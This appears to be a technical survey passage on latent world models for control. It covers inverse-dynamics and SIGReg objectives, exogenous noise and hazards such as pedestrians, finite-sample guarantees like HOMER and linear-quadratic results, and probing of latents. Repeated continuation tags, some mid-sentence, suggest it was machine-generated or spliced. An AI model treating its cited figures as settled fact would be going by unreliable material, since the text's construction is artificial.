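The linear-quadratic regulator, which uses a linear approximation of the forward model around the balanced position, failed on CartPole with every SIGReg-only model in the main comparison. The cross-entropy method, replanning after every action, balanced the pole with the same models, so their latents must have contained enough information about the pole to balance it. Toso and colleagues attribute the regulator's failure to the models being inaccurate near the balance point.

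So CartPole isn't an instance of the lemma, which covers cases where the information is missing altogether. The latent had 192 dimensions for a four-variable system, and the encoder received the four variables as measurements alongside the images. When Toso and colleagues removed these measurements from models built on a frozen image encoder, every controller failed, with or without an inverse dynamics loss. The 100 percent result therefore doesn't show that the endpoint loss can extract an unstable motion from images alone.

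A good latent also doesn't guarantee a good forward model. When the encoder received only the physical measurements, the regulator's success rate with the endpoint loss was 80 percent if the forward model was a transformer and 0 if it was a simpler network. With features from a frozen encoder called iBOT, adding the endpoint loss raised the regulator's success rate from 0 to 100 percent, but no version based on DINOv2, another frozen encoder, gave a working regulator. Near the balance point, DINOv2's features moved 22 to 26 times as far as the physical state, while iBOT's moved about as far as the state.

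Walker2D is stronger evidence for the loss, because a sampling-based planner failed there with the SIGReg models too. The planner covered 14.43 meters with the true simulator and nearly two thirds of that distance with the endpoint model. In all cases, it helped that the search started from the actions of a policy that could already walk. Toso and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

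### Action recovery as the only safeguard against collapse

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) drops SIGReg and uses the prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times the one-step inverse dynamics loss. In moving a cube with a robot arm, planning succeeded in 84 percent of trials, compared with 59 percent for the same architecture with SIGReg. On three two-dimensional tasks, the two methods did about equally well. The weight $\lambda$ needs tuning for each task. The chosen values ranged from 0.1 to 30, and the best value for navigating two rooms reduced planning to near-random performance on the Reacher arm.

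Small artificial worlds show what this loss keeps. In one, the agent moves a dot while a second dot moves at random. The latent used only two of its 64 dimensions, to encode the position of the agent's dot. The second dot's motion can't be predicted, so encoding it would have raised the prediction loss without helping the decoder. In another world, a triangle moves and turns. Pictures decoded from the latent showed a round blur in the right place when the actions controlled only the triangle's movement, and a sharp triangle pointing the right way when they also controlled its turning.

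The latent only partly retains information about things that the agent moves indirectly. In Push-T, a linear probe predicted the block's orientation from the latent with an $R^2$ of 0.66, compared with 0.93 under SIGReg. The motion of the agent's own dot may reveal most of each action, so information about the block would add little for the decoder.

Delta-JEPA (Zhang et al.) criticizes decoders that receive two latents side by side. The forward model takes the action as an input, so training can put a cue about the action in the next latent, which the decoder can read without the latents representing any real movement. Delta-JEPA's decoder therefore receives only the difference $z_{t+1}-z_t$. The method succeeded in 79 percent of cube-moving trials and all two-room trials, compared with 64 and 75 percent for LeWorldModel. But a coordinate that records a fixed obstacle is the same before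 and after the action, so it cancels out of the difference, and the action loss doesn't train the encoder to keep it.

### When a pedestrian counts as noise

Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their latent may discard information unrelated to the actions, and they consider this "a feature rather than a bug". An older line of theory makes it the goal. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, split the state into a controllable part $s$ and an exogenous part $e$, which evolves on its own:

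$$P(s',e'\mid s,e,a)=T(s'\mid s,a)\,T_e(e'\mid e).$$

Their method, AC-State, trains a network to predict the agent's first action from the current latent and the latent $k$ steps later, for various values of $k$. It searches for the encoder with the fewest distinct latents among those that predict equally well. Lamb and colleagues prove that this encoder keeps exactly the controllable part. They assume that there are finitely many controllable states, that these states change without randomness, and that the behavior policy explores widely and does not depend on the exogenous part.

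One experiment tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and bobbing toy birds. Its latent state matched the nine positions perfectly and did not vary with the background. A one-step inverse model merged three different arm positions into one latent state, as the theory had predicted.

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found gaps in the proof. AC-State is sure to separate two states only if both can be reached from some third state in the same number of steps and training looks that many steps ahead. Lamb and colleagues had assumed that looking $D$ steps ahead is enough, where $D$ is the most steps ever needed to get from one state to another. Levine and colleagues give a four-state example with $D=3$ in which separating two of the states requires looking four steps ahead. In general,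 up to $2D^2+D$ steps may be necessary.

If the system is periodic, so that it can return to a state only after, say, an even number of steps, AC-State may fail no matter how many steps it uses. Adding a latent prediction loss fixes this. In a periodic maze, AC-State learned a usable latent in 1 of 20 training runs, and the version with the added loss did so in 19. Levine and colleagues describe the failures as edge cases, since AC-State works with $D$ steps if the agent can stay put in even one state.

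A correct separation can still be unsafe. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a divided freeway, where an encoder should ignore the cars on the far side of the barrier. If one of those cars breaks through, a planner using that encoder's latent state has no information about it. Their result that the controllable part is enough for optimal behavior holds only if the reward doesn't depend on the exogenous part, but a penalty for hitting a pedestrian does. The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any controllable state to any other, which they acknowledge excludes unsafe environments and irreversible changes.

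In their strict definition, something is exogenous only if it can never interact with the agent. An obstacle that blocks the robot arm belongs to the controllable part because it changes what the arm's actions do. A pedestrian who would step aside for a robot, or stop it on impact, belongs there for the same reason. But training can use only the interactions in the data. If no recorded arm ever touched the obstacle and no recorded robot ever came near a pedestrian, the encoder can't learn from the data that either one matters. Hazards therefore look like background in data from careful operation. In a safety-filter experiment described in a later section, a latent trained with inverse dynamics lost information about a block that was in plain view.

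Ivashkov and colleagues point out that the encoder may keep uncontrollable things if they are correlated with the actions in the data. An operator's reactions can create such a correlation, as when a driver brakes for pedestrians. But if two successive images already show the car slowing down, the decoder can identify the braking without information about the pedestrian.

### Objectives that keep what the agent cannot change

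Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, compare training objectives by how much information they preserve. One of them, forward information, is

$$H(z')-H(z'\mid z,a),$$

where $H$ is entropy and the prime marks the next time step. It is high when the next latent varies a lot but the current latent and action leave little doubt about it. Rakelly and colleagues prove that an encoder that maximizes this quantity is sufficient for optimal control under every reward function defined on the state. A designer could therefore add a cost for hitting pedestrians after training the encoder.

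A pedestrian's current position partly predicts the next one, so an encoder that drops the pedestrian loses forward information. An obstacle that stays still during each recording but changes place between recordings also contributes forward information. Only things that carry no information from one step to the next, such as fresh camera noise, contribute none.

Maximizing inverse information, which measures how much the next latent reveals about the action, gives no such guarantee. Rakelly and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose latent lacks the color of the traffic light. They prove that making the latent also predict the immediate reward doesn't solve the problem. While the car is approaching the junction, for example, a red light and a green one may bring the same reward, so the encoder can give them the same latent until it is too late to brake.

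The guarantee for forward information assumes that training finds the best of all possible encoders. LeWorldModel's loss resembles forward information because SIGReg spreads the latents out while the prediction loss makes them predictable. But a latent that is too small can't hold everything predictable, and the objective doesn't prioritize a pedestrian over the traffic behind the barrier. Reconstruction has a similar weakness because it favors whatever covers many pixels. Keeping both the tipping load and the pedestrian therefore requires either a large enough latent or a loss that targets them. An inverse dynamics loss can target the load, but not a pedestrian whom the recorded actions never affected.

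Some designs keep what the agent can't control in a separate part of the latent. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) assigns 128 latent dimensions to what the agent controls and 64 to everything else. The inverse dynamics loss applies to the first part, and an opposing loss removes information about the actions from the second. With two colored rectangles moving through the image as distractions, CF-JEPA succeeded in 48 percent of trials on Reacher, compared with 10 percent for the sensorimotor model and 7 percent for LeWorldModel. Without distractions, it did worse than LeWorldModel on two of four tasks, by 25 and 18 percentage points.

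CF-JEPA's planner uses only the controllable part, so it ignores a person who walks into the scene just as it ignores a colored rectangle. CF-JEPA keeps the other part, with its own forward model, and a safety check could read it. Byrd and colleagues didn't try this.

*Iso-Dream* (2022) predicts the uncontrollable part several steps ahead, so that an agent in the CARLA driving simulator can anticipate where other vehicles will be and avoid collisions. But other drivers react to the agent, so the two parts aren't fully separate. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023), an agent whose model treated them as fully separate failed to predict that other cars would slow down when it changed lanes. Adding a link from the controllable part to the uncontrollable one improved those predictions.

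*CausalDreamer* (2026) divides the latent into four parts, according to whether the agent can control what each part represents and whether it affects the reward. A pedestrian belongs in the part for things that affect the reward but that the agent can't control. Reward prediction trains the model to put the pedestrian there only if the recorded rewards depended on pedestrians.

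## Learning encoder and dynamics together from finite data

The recovery theorems for LeJEPA and for controlled worlds describe a perfect optimum of training, and they don't give the amount of data a learner needs to get near it. They also take the data as given, although an agent with a poor latent may never collect the recordings that would improve it. A finite-sample guarantee gives an amount of data that is enough, with high probability, to bring the learned policy within a chosen distance of the best one. Researchers have proved such guarantees for linear systems with quadratic costs and for worlds in which a few hidden states generate all the images.

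### Learning a linear world from its costs

In Part I of *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show that an agent can learn a latent model of a linear world by predicting costs, without ever predicting an observation. In Part II, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend this to systems that run indefinitely. The agent sees the state only through noisy measurements:

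$$s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t+\text{noise},\qquad o_t=Cs_t+\text{noise},\qquad c_t=s_t^\top Qs_t+a_t^\top Ra_t .$$

An engineer who knew every matrix could solve this problem exactly. A Kalman filter, which is an observer tuned to the noise, would estimate the state, and the linear-quadratic regulator would act on the estimate. That estimate is very nearly a linear function $z_t=Mh_t$ of the recent history $h_t$, meaning the last $H$ observations and actions. The learner has to find $M$ and a model of the dynamics from data:

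1. Apply random Gaussian actions and record the observations and costs.
2. Add up the costs of the next few steps, leaving out the part due to the actions, and fit this sum with $h_t^\top N h_t+b$.
3. Factor $N$ into $M^\top M$. The matrix $M$ is the encoder, and the number of clearly positive eigenvalues of $N$ is the latent dimension.
4. Encode the data and fit a linear forward model to the latents by least squares.
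5. Fit the cost as a quadratic function of the latent, then compute the regulator for the learned model.

The second step adds up several costs because a single cost may not depend on the whole state. Suppose a cart's position follows $p_{t+1}=0.8p_t+v_t$, its speed follows $v_{t+1}=0.5v_t$, and the cost at each time step is $p_t^2$. This cost does not depend on the current speed, but the total over two time steps, $p_t^2+(0.8p_t+v_t)^2$, does, and it is zero only if position and speed are both zero.

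The theorem assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, so it doesn't cover hazards that never do, like the vase. A hazard that affects the cost only slightly also changes the latent only slightly. Without actions or noise, the squared length of the latent equals the cost of the next few steps. If a unit of a load's tilt adds a ten-thousandth as much to the cost as a unit of position, and both decay at the same rate, a unit of tilt moves the latent a hundredth as far.

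The system must also be controllable, so that random actions push the state in every direction. It must be stable too, which rules out the load whose tilt grows by 25 percent per step. Part I suggests relaxing this condition if someone supplies a controller that stabilizes the system, but then an engineer has to solve the dangerous part of the problem before learning starts.

For a single recording of $T$ steps, Part II proves that the average cost per step exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most a constant divided by $T$, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the data roughly halves this bound. The constant is polynomial in the history length and in the numbers of states, actions and measurements.

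Part I treats systems whose matrices change over time, learned from $n$ separate recordings. Its guarantee is much weaker for the first few steps, before the random actions have moved the state in every direction. The part of the gap from these steps shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. With too little data, the learned policy may do worse in these steps than taking no action.

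Learning from costs also needs more data than learning to predict observations, because each step supplies only one number and the fit is quadratic. With a history of 200 numbers, $N$ has 20,100 independent entries. With a single 64-by-64 grayscale image, it would have about 8.4 million.

### When the forward model uses different coordinates

Part II also analyzes a MuZero-style method for learning the dynamics. The method uses the history and the current action to predict the summed costs starting one step later, then factors the result as before. But rotating or flipping a latent doesn't change its squared length, so the encoder and the forward model can end up with different coordinates.

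Suppose the tilt of a one-dimensional load follows $u_{t+1}=0.8u_t+0.6a_t$, with cost $u^2$. The forward model $f(z,a)=-0.8z-0.6a$ predicts the next cost perfectly, even though it has the wrong sign. If the tilt starts at 1 and the agent does nothing in the first step, the true tilt after two steps is $0.64+0.6a$, where $a$ is the second action, but the model predicts $0.64-0.6a$. To level the load, a planner using this model chooses $a\approx1.07$, which makes the tilt 1.28, twice what it would have been with no correction.

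Tian and colleagues fix this by fitting one more matrix, which maps the predicted latents onto the encoder's latents for the next step. The MuZero-style version then has the same guarantee as the explicit one. MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps ahead, where a wrong sign changes the predicted costs, as in the example. Tian and colleagues' proof doesn't cover multi-step prediction, because its loss contains high powers of $A$ and is hard to analyze.

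The nonlinear systems used in practice have no comparable guarantee. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three latent world models on continuous-control tasks and found that high reward did not imply faithful latent dynamics, especially when the models learned from pixels. The dynamics were much harder to learn from nonlinear observations, even when those observations contained all the relevant information about the state.

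### A few hidden states behind endless images

A block MDP is a world with a finite set of hidden states that produce images. No two states produce the same image, so a perfect encoder could always identify the state. But the agent may never see the same image twice, so it can't learn by counting visits to images. Instead, it searches a large class $\Phi$ of candidate encoders. The data a good algorithm needs grows polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps, but only with the logarithm of the size of $\Phi$.

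Training the encoder and the dynamics together can fail because the encoder also guides exploration. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (Amortila, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a combination lock, where one wrong action at any step makes the final reward unreachable. Until the agent opens the lock, every reward is zero, so an encoder that maps every image to the same latent state has no prediction error. With that encoder, the agent can't tell progress from failure, and its exploration may take exponentially long to reach the reward that would show that the encoder is wrong.

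One-step inverse models, which merged positions of the robot arm in the AC-State experiment, can also cause an agent to miss states while exploring. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) describes a world where such a model can merge two states because the same action leads to both. If the agent then learns a policy for reaching the merged state, that policy may only ever reach one of the two.

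Reconstruction can fail differently, by making the encoder keep noise and drop a rare hazard. Suppose an image consists of many random bits and one bit that marks a hazard, which is present in 1 percent of images, and the encoder can keep only one bit. If it drops the hazard bit, the decoder can always guess "no hazard" and be wrong 1 percent of the time, whereas it would guess a dropped random bit wrong half the time. Keeping a random bit therefore lowers the reconstruction error most.

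### How HOMER explores and encodes at the same time

HOMER, the algorithm in the 2019 paper, builds its encoder one time step at a time:

1. Use the policies learned so far to reach the states of the previous step, take a random action, and record the image before, the action and the image after.
2. Leave half of these transitions as they are. In the other half, replace the last image with one from an unrelated transition.
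3. Train a classifier to tell real transitions from fakes. It sees each image only through an encoder that outputs one of $N$ codes.
4. For each code, train a policy that makes the agent as likely as possible to reach it.
5. Move on to the next time step.

The best possible classifier gives a real transition from $x$ to $x'$ the probability

$$\frac{T(x'\mid x,a)}{T(x'\mid x,a)+\rho(x')},$$

where $T$ is the transition probability and $\rho(x')$ is how often $x'$ appears in the data. If two images share a code, the classifier has to give them the same answer for every earlier image and action. That is possible only if every policy visits the two images in the same proportion. A policy that reaches the code as often as possible therefore also reaches each of the two images as often as possible, so merging them doesn't hinder exploration.

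Misra and colleagues prove that HOMER finds a set of policies that includes, for each hidden state, one that reaches it with at least half the highest probability any policy could achieve. It can then learn a nearly optimal policy for any reward function, so a designer could specify the cost function after exploration. But exploration trains the agent to reach every state, including those in the failure set, so it should be run in a simulator.

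The bound is also far too large to be practical. The number of episodes grows as $1/\eta^3$, where $\eta$ is the highest probability of reaching the least accessible state under any policy. With 10 hidden states, 10 actions, 10 steps and $\eta=0.5$, the leading term is about $8\times10^{13}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The experiments needed far less data. In a combination lock with 100 steps and 10 actions, random play would succeed once in $10^{100}$ episodes. HOMER solved it within the limit of 10 million episodes, while two standard algorithms with exploration bonuses failed on locks longer than 25 steps. The observations were rotated, noisy vectors, which are easier to decode than camera images.

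### Why an easy hidden world can be hard to learn

Amortila and colleagues find that problems that are easy when an agent sees the hidden state often stop being easy when it has to learn the encoder, even if it knows the hidden dynamics perfectly.

Their counterexample has $N$ binary trees, each with $N$ leaves. Each episode starts at the root of a random tree, and the agent earns a reward only at the leaf whose number matches the tree. The observations shift the tree numbers by an unknown amount. An agent that knew the shift would succeed at once, but one that doesn't must guess, and each episode tests only one of the $N$ possible shifts. With 10 choices per episode, $N$ is 1,024, and each further choice doubles it. The class $\Phi$ also has $N$ candidates, so the required data grow almost in proportion to the size of $\Phi$ instead of its logarithm.

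The counterexample carries over to many problems that are easy because of some structure in their values, such as worlds that become small once the learner merges states with the same optimal values. An agent needs a good encoder to exploit this structure, but the structure isn't enough to learn one. This is a reason for caution about methods like MuZero that learn a latent through values, although the result concerns the worst case. Whether the same holds for worlds with bisimulation structure is an open question.

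Structure in the transitions helps more. Amortila and colleagues prove that learning is tractable if the hidden world has a small value of

$$C=\min_{\mu}\max_{s,a,s'}\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu(s')},$$

where $\mu$ is a single probability distribution over states. A small $C$ means that one distribution gives every state a fair share of the probability that any transition can give it. With a finite number of states, $C$ is at most that number, because $\mu$ can treat all states equally.

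Amortila and colleagues also give two ways to turn any algorithm for the hidden world into one that works from images. In the first, a simulator reveals the true states after each training episode. A typical algorithm then needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^5$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. The second uses latent prediction without access to true states, but adds a bonus for latent models that predict a high reward. In the combination lock, the collapsed model predicts no reward, so the learner prefers a model that predicts one at the end and goes there to test the prediction. The bound for this method grows as $1/\varepsilon^{14}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a factor of $10^{14}$, compared with $10^5$ for the first method. The second method also needs extra assumptions about the model class, and they don't know whether a computer can minimize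 its loss efficiently.

Later work separates data requirements from computational requirements. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025), exploring a block MDP takes a polynomial number of episodes, but how much computation it takes is a much subtler question. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes recent proofs that learning without access to the hidden state is strictly harder computationally than the corresponding supervised learning task. This favors training in a simulator that can reveal the state.

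### Learning from video without actions

Most video has no record of the actions that produced it. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) study what an encoder can learn from such video before an agent uses the encoder. In forward modeling, the encoder maps each frame to a code, and a model predicts a later frame from that code.

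They prove that forward modeling recovers the hidden states, up to relabeling, if the noise in each frame is independent of the noise in earlier frames. The videos must visit every state, and different states must lead to different distributions of later frames. The chance of assigning an image from a given state to the wrong code is at most

$$\frac{4S^3H^2}{\eta^2\beta}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal F||\Phi|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

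Here $S$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps, $\eta$ the frequency of the rarest state, $\beta$ the smallest difference between the futures of two states, and $n$ the number of videos. The logarithm depends on the sizes of the model and encoder classes and the allowed failure probability $\delta$. With $S=H=10$, $\eta=0.05$, $\beta=0.5$ and a logarithm of 20, a bound of 10 percent requires about $2\times10^{20}$ videos. Making the rarest state ten times rarer multiplies the required number of videos by 10,000.

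Exogenous noise that persists from frame to frame, such as people walking in the background, removes the guarantee. For example, a video might show nine identical mazes, each with its own moving figure, when the agent will control only one of the figures. Without recorded actions, nothing in the video shows which one. If each figure can be in 100 places, an encoder that tracks all nine needs $10^{18}$ codes, while one that tracks only the agent's figure needs 100.

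Misra and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any method that learns a fixed encoder with at most $2^{1/(4\varepsilon)-1}$ codes from video, there is a world where the agent falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best reward, however much video or later practice it gets. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound applies to every encoder with up to about 17 million codes. The same worlds can be learned from a polynomial amount of data if the actions are recorded.

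Ten moving diamonds were laid over the image in a grid world and two shooting games. Forward modeling still worked, but less well in the grid world, and it quickly got worse as the diamonds grew. A contrastive method, trained to tell whether two frames belong to the same video, failed completely, probably because the diamonds' predictable paths were enough to solve its task. Diamonds that jumped at random in every frame did little harm to forward modeling. A method that used recorded actions kept working with the moving diamonds.

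Videos of two agents can partly replace the missing actions. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, observe that only the behavior of the controllable part depends on which agent is acting; the background's does not. Suppose one agent turns left in 80 percent of its videos and another in 30 percent. The best classifier for guessing which agent made a video attributes left turns to the first agent and right turns to the second, so it learns to recognize the turn and ignore the background. Their algorithm, CRAFT, extends this idea to many steps, though they have so far tested it only on a toy problem. It has a finite-sample guarantee if the agents behave differently enough in every state.

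Forward modeling and CRAFT both assume that the recorded agents ignored the exogenous part of the world. Misra and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that people don't base decisions on noise, such as moving leaves. But drivers brake for pedestrians, so careful driving violates the assumption in situations where safety is at stake. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) covers agents that can turn toward or away from a source of noise. It points out that earlier methods for continuous controllable states, which most robots have, lack finite-sample guarantees.

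Latent action models compress the change between two frames into a "latent action" and use it to predict the second frame from the first. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a linear version of these models, every optimal latent action contains information about the future background if the background varies in every direction. The first frame doesn't show that future background, so the model can get this information only from the latent action.

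In a test of LAPA, a trained model, on robot videos, the latent action was computed from a second frame that showed a different robot. The predicted frame then resembled the substituted frame more than the true one. A planner that searched over such latent actions could select one that predicts a bystander stepping aside, though no command to the robot would make that happen. Lee and colleagues show that a few action labels, or an image encoder less sensitive to the background, reduce the problem.

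### Expected reward and constraints

The policy guarantees above concern expected reward or average cost, and none bounds how often the agent enters a failure set. If an episode's total reward is at most 1 and a crash reduces it to 0, a policy within 0.01 of the best expected reward can still crash in 1 percent of episodes. In the linear setting, Gaussian noise can push the state past any fixed limit, so no controller can guarantee that the state will stay within one forever.

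| Setting | Training objective | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Reward or constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system that changes over time: Tian and colleagues, Part I | Predict summed costs, then the next latent | Stable, controllable, every part of the state affects the cost | Near-optimal policy, with a weaker rate in the first steps | Expected cost only |
| Fixed linear system: Tian and colleagues, Part II | Predict summed costs, with explicit or MuZero-style dynamics | As above | Gap in average cost shrinks as $1/T$ | Expected cost only |
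| Block MDP: HOMER | Tell real transitions from fakes | Finitely many states, all reachable | Policies that reach every state, then a near-optimal policy | Expected value of any reward, including one named later |
| Hidden state revealed after each episode: Amortila and colleagues | Classify images by true state | $\Phi$ contains the true encoder | Near-optimal policy, given a good algorithm for the hidden world | Expected reward only |
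| Hidden state never revealed: Amortila and colleagues | Latent prediction plus a bonus for promised reward | Rich enough model class, states that one distribution can cover | Near-optimal policy, perhaps at a prohibitive computing cost | Expected reward only |
| Video with independent noise: Misra and colleagues | Predict later frames | All states appear, and their futures differ | Hidden states up to relabeling, then a near-optimal policy | Expected reward only, though a designer could label unsafe codes |
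| Video with persistent background: Misra and colleagues | Any objective without actions | Compact, frozen encoder | None in general | Neither |
| Videos of two agents: Levine and colleagues | Compare the agents' transitions | Agents differ in every state and ignore the background | Controllable states up to relabeling | Neither directly, and the latent omits uncontrollable hazards |

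## Testing what a trained latent has kept

Trained systems rarely meet the assumptions of the theorems on recovery and learning, so an engineer has to test what a particular latent contains. The published tests support four different findings that are easy to confuse. For a cart whose load can tip over, they are:

- A separate program can read the load's tilt from the latent of a real image.
- It can also read the tilt from the latents that the forward model predicts.
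- Latent distances put states in the order that the task requires. For example, a badly tilted load is farther from a level one than a slightly tilted load is.
- A planner that uses the model succeeds at the task.

None of these findings guarantees the next, and planning sometimes succeeds even though latent distance ranks plans badly.

### What a probe shows

Researchers freeze the world model and train a probe to estimate a known quantity, such as tilt, from the latents. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent coordinates. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also estimate quantities that the latents encode along a curve. If a probe estimates tilt accurately on new recordings, the latents contain information about tilt, at least in similar scenes.

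A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success. The latent may lack the information, the probe may be too simple or have too few labels, or the images may never have shown the quantity. In *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, Subramanian (2026) trained world models on images of soft objects pushed around in a simulator. Probes could barely distinguish stiffer objects from softer ones, but they did no better when given the full-resolution images, or even the simulator's record of positions, velocities and deformations. The pushes had barely revealed the objects' stiffness, so the encoder did not cause the failure.

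The score also has to work when hazards are rare. If the load is dangerously tilted in 1 percent of images, a probe that always outputs "safe" is right 99 percent of the time. AUROC avoids this problem because a constant output scores 0.5.

An accurate linear probe is weaker evidence of what a network has learned than it seems. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which a neural network received a scrambled version of two true variables. Once the network had about 100 features, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, even when the network was untrained, because a large enough collection of random features contains nearly all the information in its input.

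Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also ran the regression in reverse, to measure how much of the features' variance the true variables explain. At a width of 1,024, the share was about 20 percent for the untrained network and between 78 and 99 percent for trained ones, depending on the penalty on large weights during training. This share matters to a planner that minimizes latent distance. If the tilt explains 1 percent of the latent's variance, it contributes only about 1 percent of the average squared distance between two latents, so the planner's cost hardly depends on it.

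Decoding a quantity also does not show that the model uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 paper on language models, gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, even though the task requires no planning.

Probe scores can also fail to distinguish good planners from bad ones. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* compares four variants of LeWorldModel on Push-T. Linear probes read the state from the latents with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90 for all four, but planning success ranged from 49 to 93 percent. In the Reacher experiments of Klindt and colleagues, by contrast, control cost tracked the linear $R^2$ consistently across models. The two results are compatible if planning suffers when $R^2$ is low, but small differences near 0.9 barely predict planning success.

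### From encoded to imagined latents

A planner works mostly with predicted latents, so these must also retain information about hazards. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*. Their world model has a recurrent forward model like Dreamer's. While the car drives, the model uses each new image to correct its latent, producing the posterior. During planning there are no new images, so the model has to use its uncorrected prediction, the prior.

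A small network, trained alongside the world model, learned to detect obstacles from posterior latents. In a test on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, the world model imagined 15 steps ahead under the agent's planned actions. The detector's AUROC was 0.85 on the posterior latents, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after 15.

The planner's uncertainty signal, which measured disagreement among five networks that each predict the next latent, was barely better than chance at detecting the obstacle. Its AUROC was 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. The networks had apparently all lost information about the obstacle in the same way.

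Kwon and colleagues conclude that the forward model loses information about the obstacle, but they acknowledge that the detector was trained only on posterior latents. Some of the decline in its score may therefore come from a mismatch between those latents and the predicted ones. They argue that a fixed mismatch would lower the score once, whereas the score kept falling. But predicted latents can drift farther from real ones at every step, so the mismatch could also grow. The study also had no obstacle labels for the predicted steps, and if the planned actions took the car past the obstacle, a lower score would be correct.

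The car avoided none of the obstacles unless it received their coordinates from the simulator. This doesn't show that the missing coordinates caused the failures, because the version without them also lacked the obstacle penalty, the emergency steering and several other aids. The study covers a single trained model.

In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) trained a network on pairs of real LeWorldModel latents to estimate how many steps apart they were. With the released model, the network's average error was 10.4 frames on real latents and 18.0 when one latent in each pair was imagined. After training on both kinds of pair, the error on imagined latents fell to 8.2. Most of the information had survived, but in a form that the first network couldn't decode. A fair test therefore also needs a probe trained on imagined latents.

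Decoding predicted latents into images is a weaker check. *Mind the Gap* (2026) decoded predictions from a hierarchical version of LeWorldModel into plausible images, with only a moderate loss of quality. But a plausible image can still omit an obstacle, as the hallucinations in Hansen and Wang's study showed.

A probe trained only on imagined latents can overstate what they have kept, because it may read the kind of copied action cue that Delta-JEPA's decoder was built to avoid. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore train one action probe on real transitions and another on predicted ones, then test each on both. Training Push-T models to make actions readable from predicted transitions cut the error on those transitions from 0.17 to 0.01 but barely changed the error on real ones. A probe trained on the predictions did much worse on real transitions, which showed that the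 model had learned to encode actions in its predictions differently from how real transitions encode them. On the cube task, planning success had a rank correlation of 0.81 with how readable actions were from real transitions, compared with 0.50 for prediction loss.

Being able to read an action from a prediction also doesn't show that the model predicts the action's effect. To test for this, *Do-JEPA* (2026) saves the full state of the simulator and runs it forward twice, with different actions but the same random events. Any difference between the two outcomes is then due to the action.

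Subramanian used the same method and traced the difference from the objects through the images and encoded latents to the predictions. In 41.5 percent of one-step comparisons, the objects moved differently but the images were identical, so no forward model trained on those images could have predicted a visible difference. Among the comparisons with the clearest visible differences, the change in the prediction was typically 0.5 percent as large as the change in the encoded outcome in one training run and 2.2 percent in another, measured as squared distances. The predictor still responded to the current latent, where a change of matching size moved its output 190 times as much as the change of action in one run and 53 times as much in the other.

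### When latent distance misorders states

Singh's experiments also show that a latent can encode position accurately even when latent distance is a poor guide for planning. In TwoRoom, an agent moves between two rooms through a door. A linear probe recovered the agent's position from the latents of a reproduction of LeWorldModel with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Latent distance rose with true distance only up to about 80 units, then leveled off and fell slightly beyond about 120 units. A planner that minimizes latent distance could therefore improve its score by moving away from the goal. When goals were 100 steps away, 26 of the 37 failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they began.

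Singh then changed only the planning objective. The planner reached 26 percent of these goals with squared latent distance, 88 percent with distance between positions decoded by the probe, and 98 percent with a learned estimate of the number of steps. The step estimate measured straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but it took the wall into account. For points equally far apart, it was 24 percent higher if they were in different rooms. With the original paper's weights, decoded positions raised success from 14 to 70 percent, while the step estimate reached only 34 percent, probably because that model's imagined latents drift farther from real ones. These results come from one simple environment.

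### Three kinds of selective collapse

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) define measurable rates for failures of this sort. They compare latent distances with physical distances. In the cube task, they compute the physical distances from the position and angle of the gripper and the block, and from the gripper's opening and contact. They also use the name PhyLatent for their modified version of LeWorldModel.

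| Kind of collapse | What counts as a failure | LeWorldModel | PhyLatent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical invariance | The latent ranks a near scene and a far scene correctly, but not after the same change of brightness, tint or pattern in all the images | 19.6% | 11.0% |
| Physical distinguishability | A scene from the farthest quarter is at least as close in the latent as one from the nearest quarter | 45.5% | 32.8% |
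| Counterfactual dynamics | Encoded real outcomes show correctly which of two pairs of actions differs more in its effects, but predicted outcomes don't | 14.5% | 7.7% |

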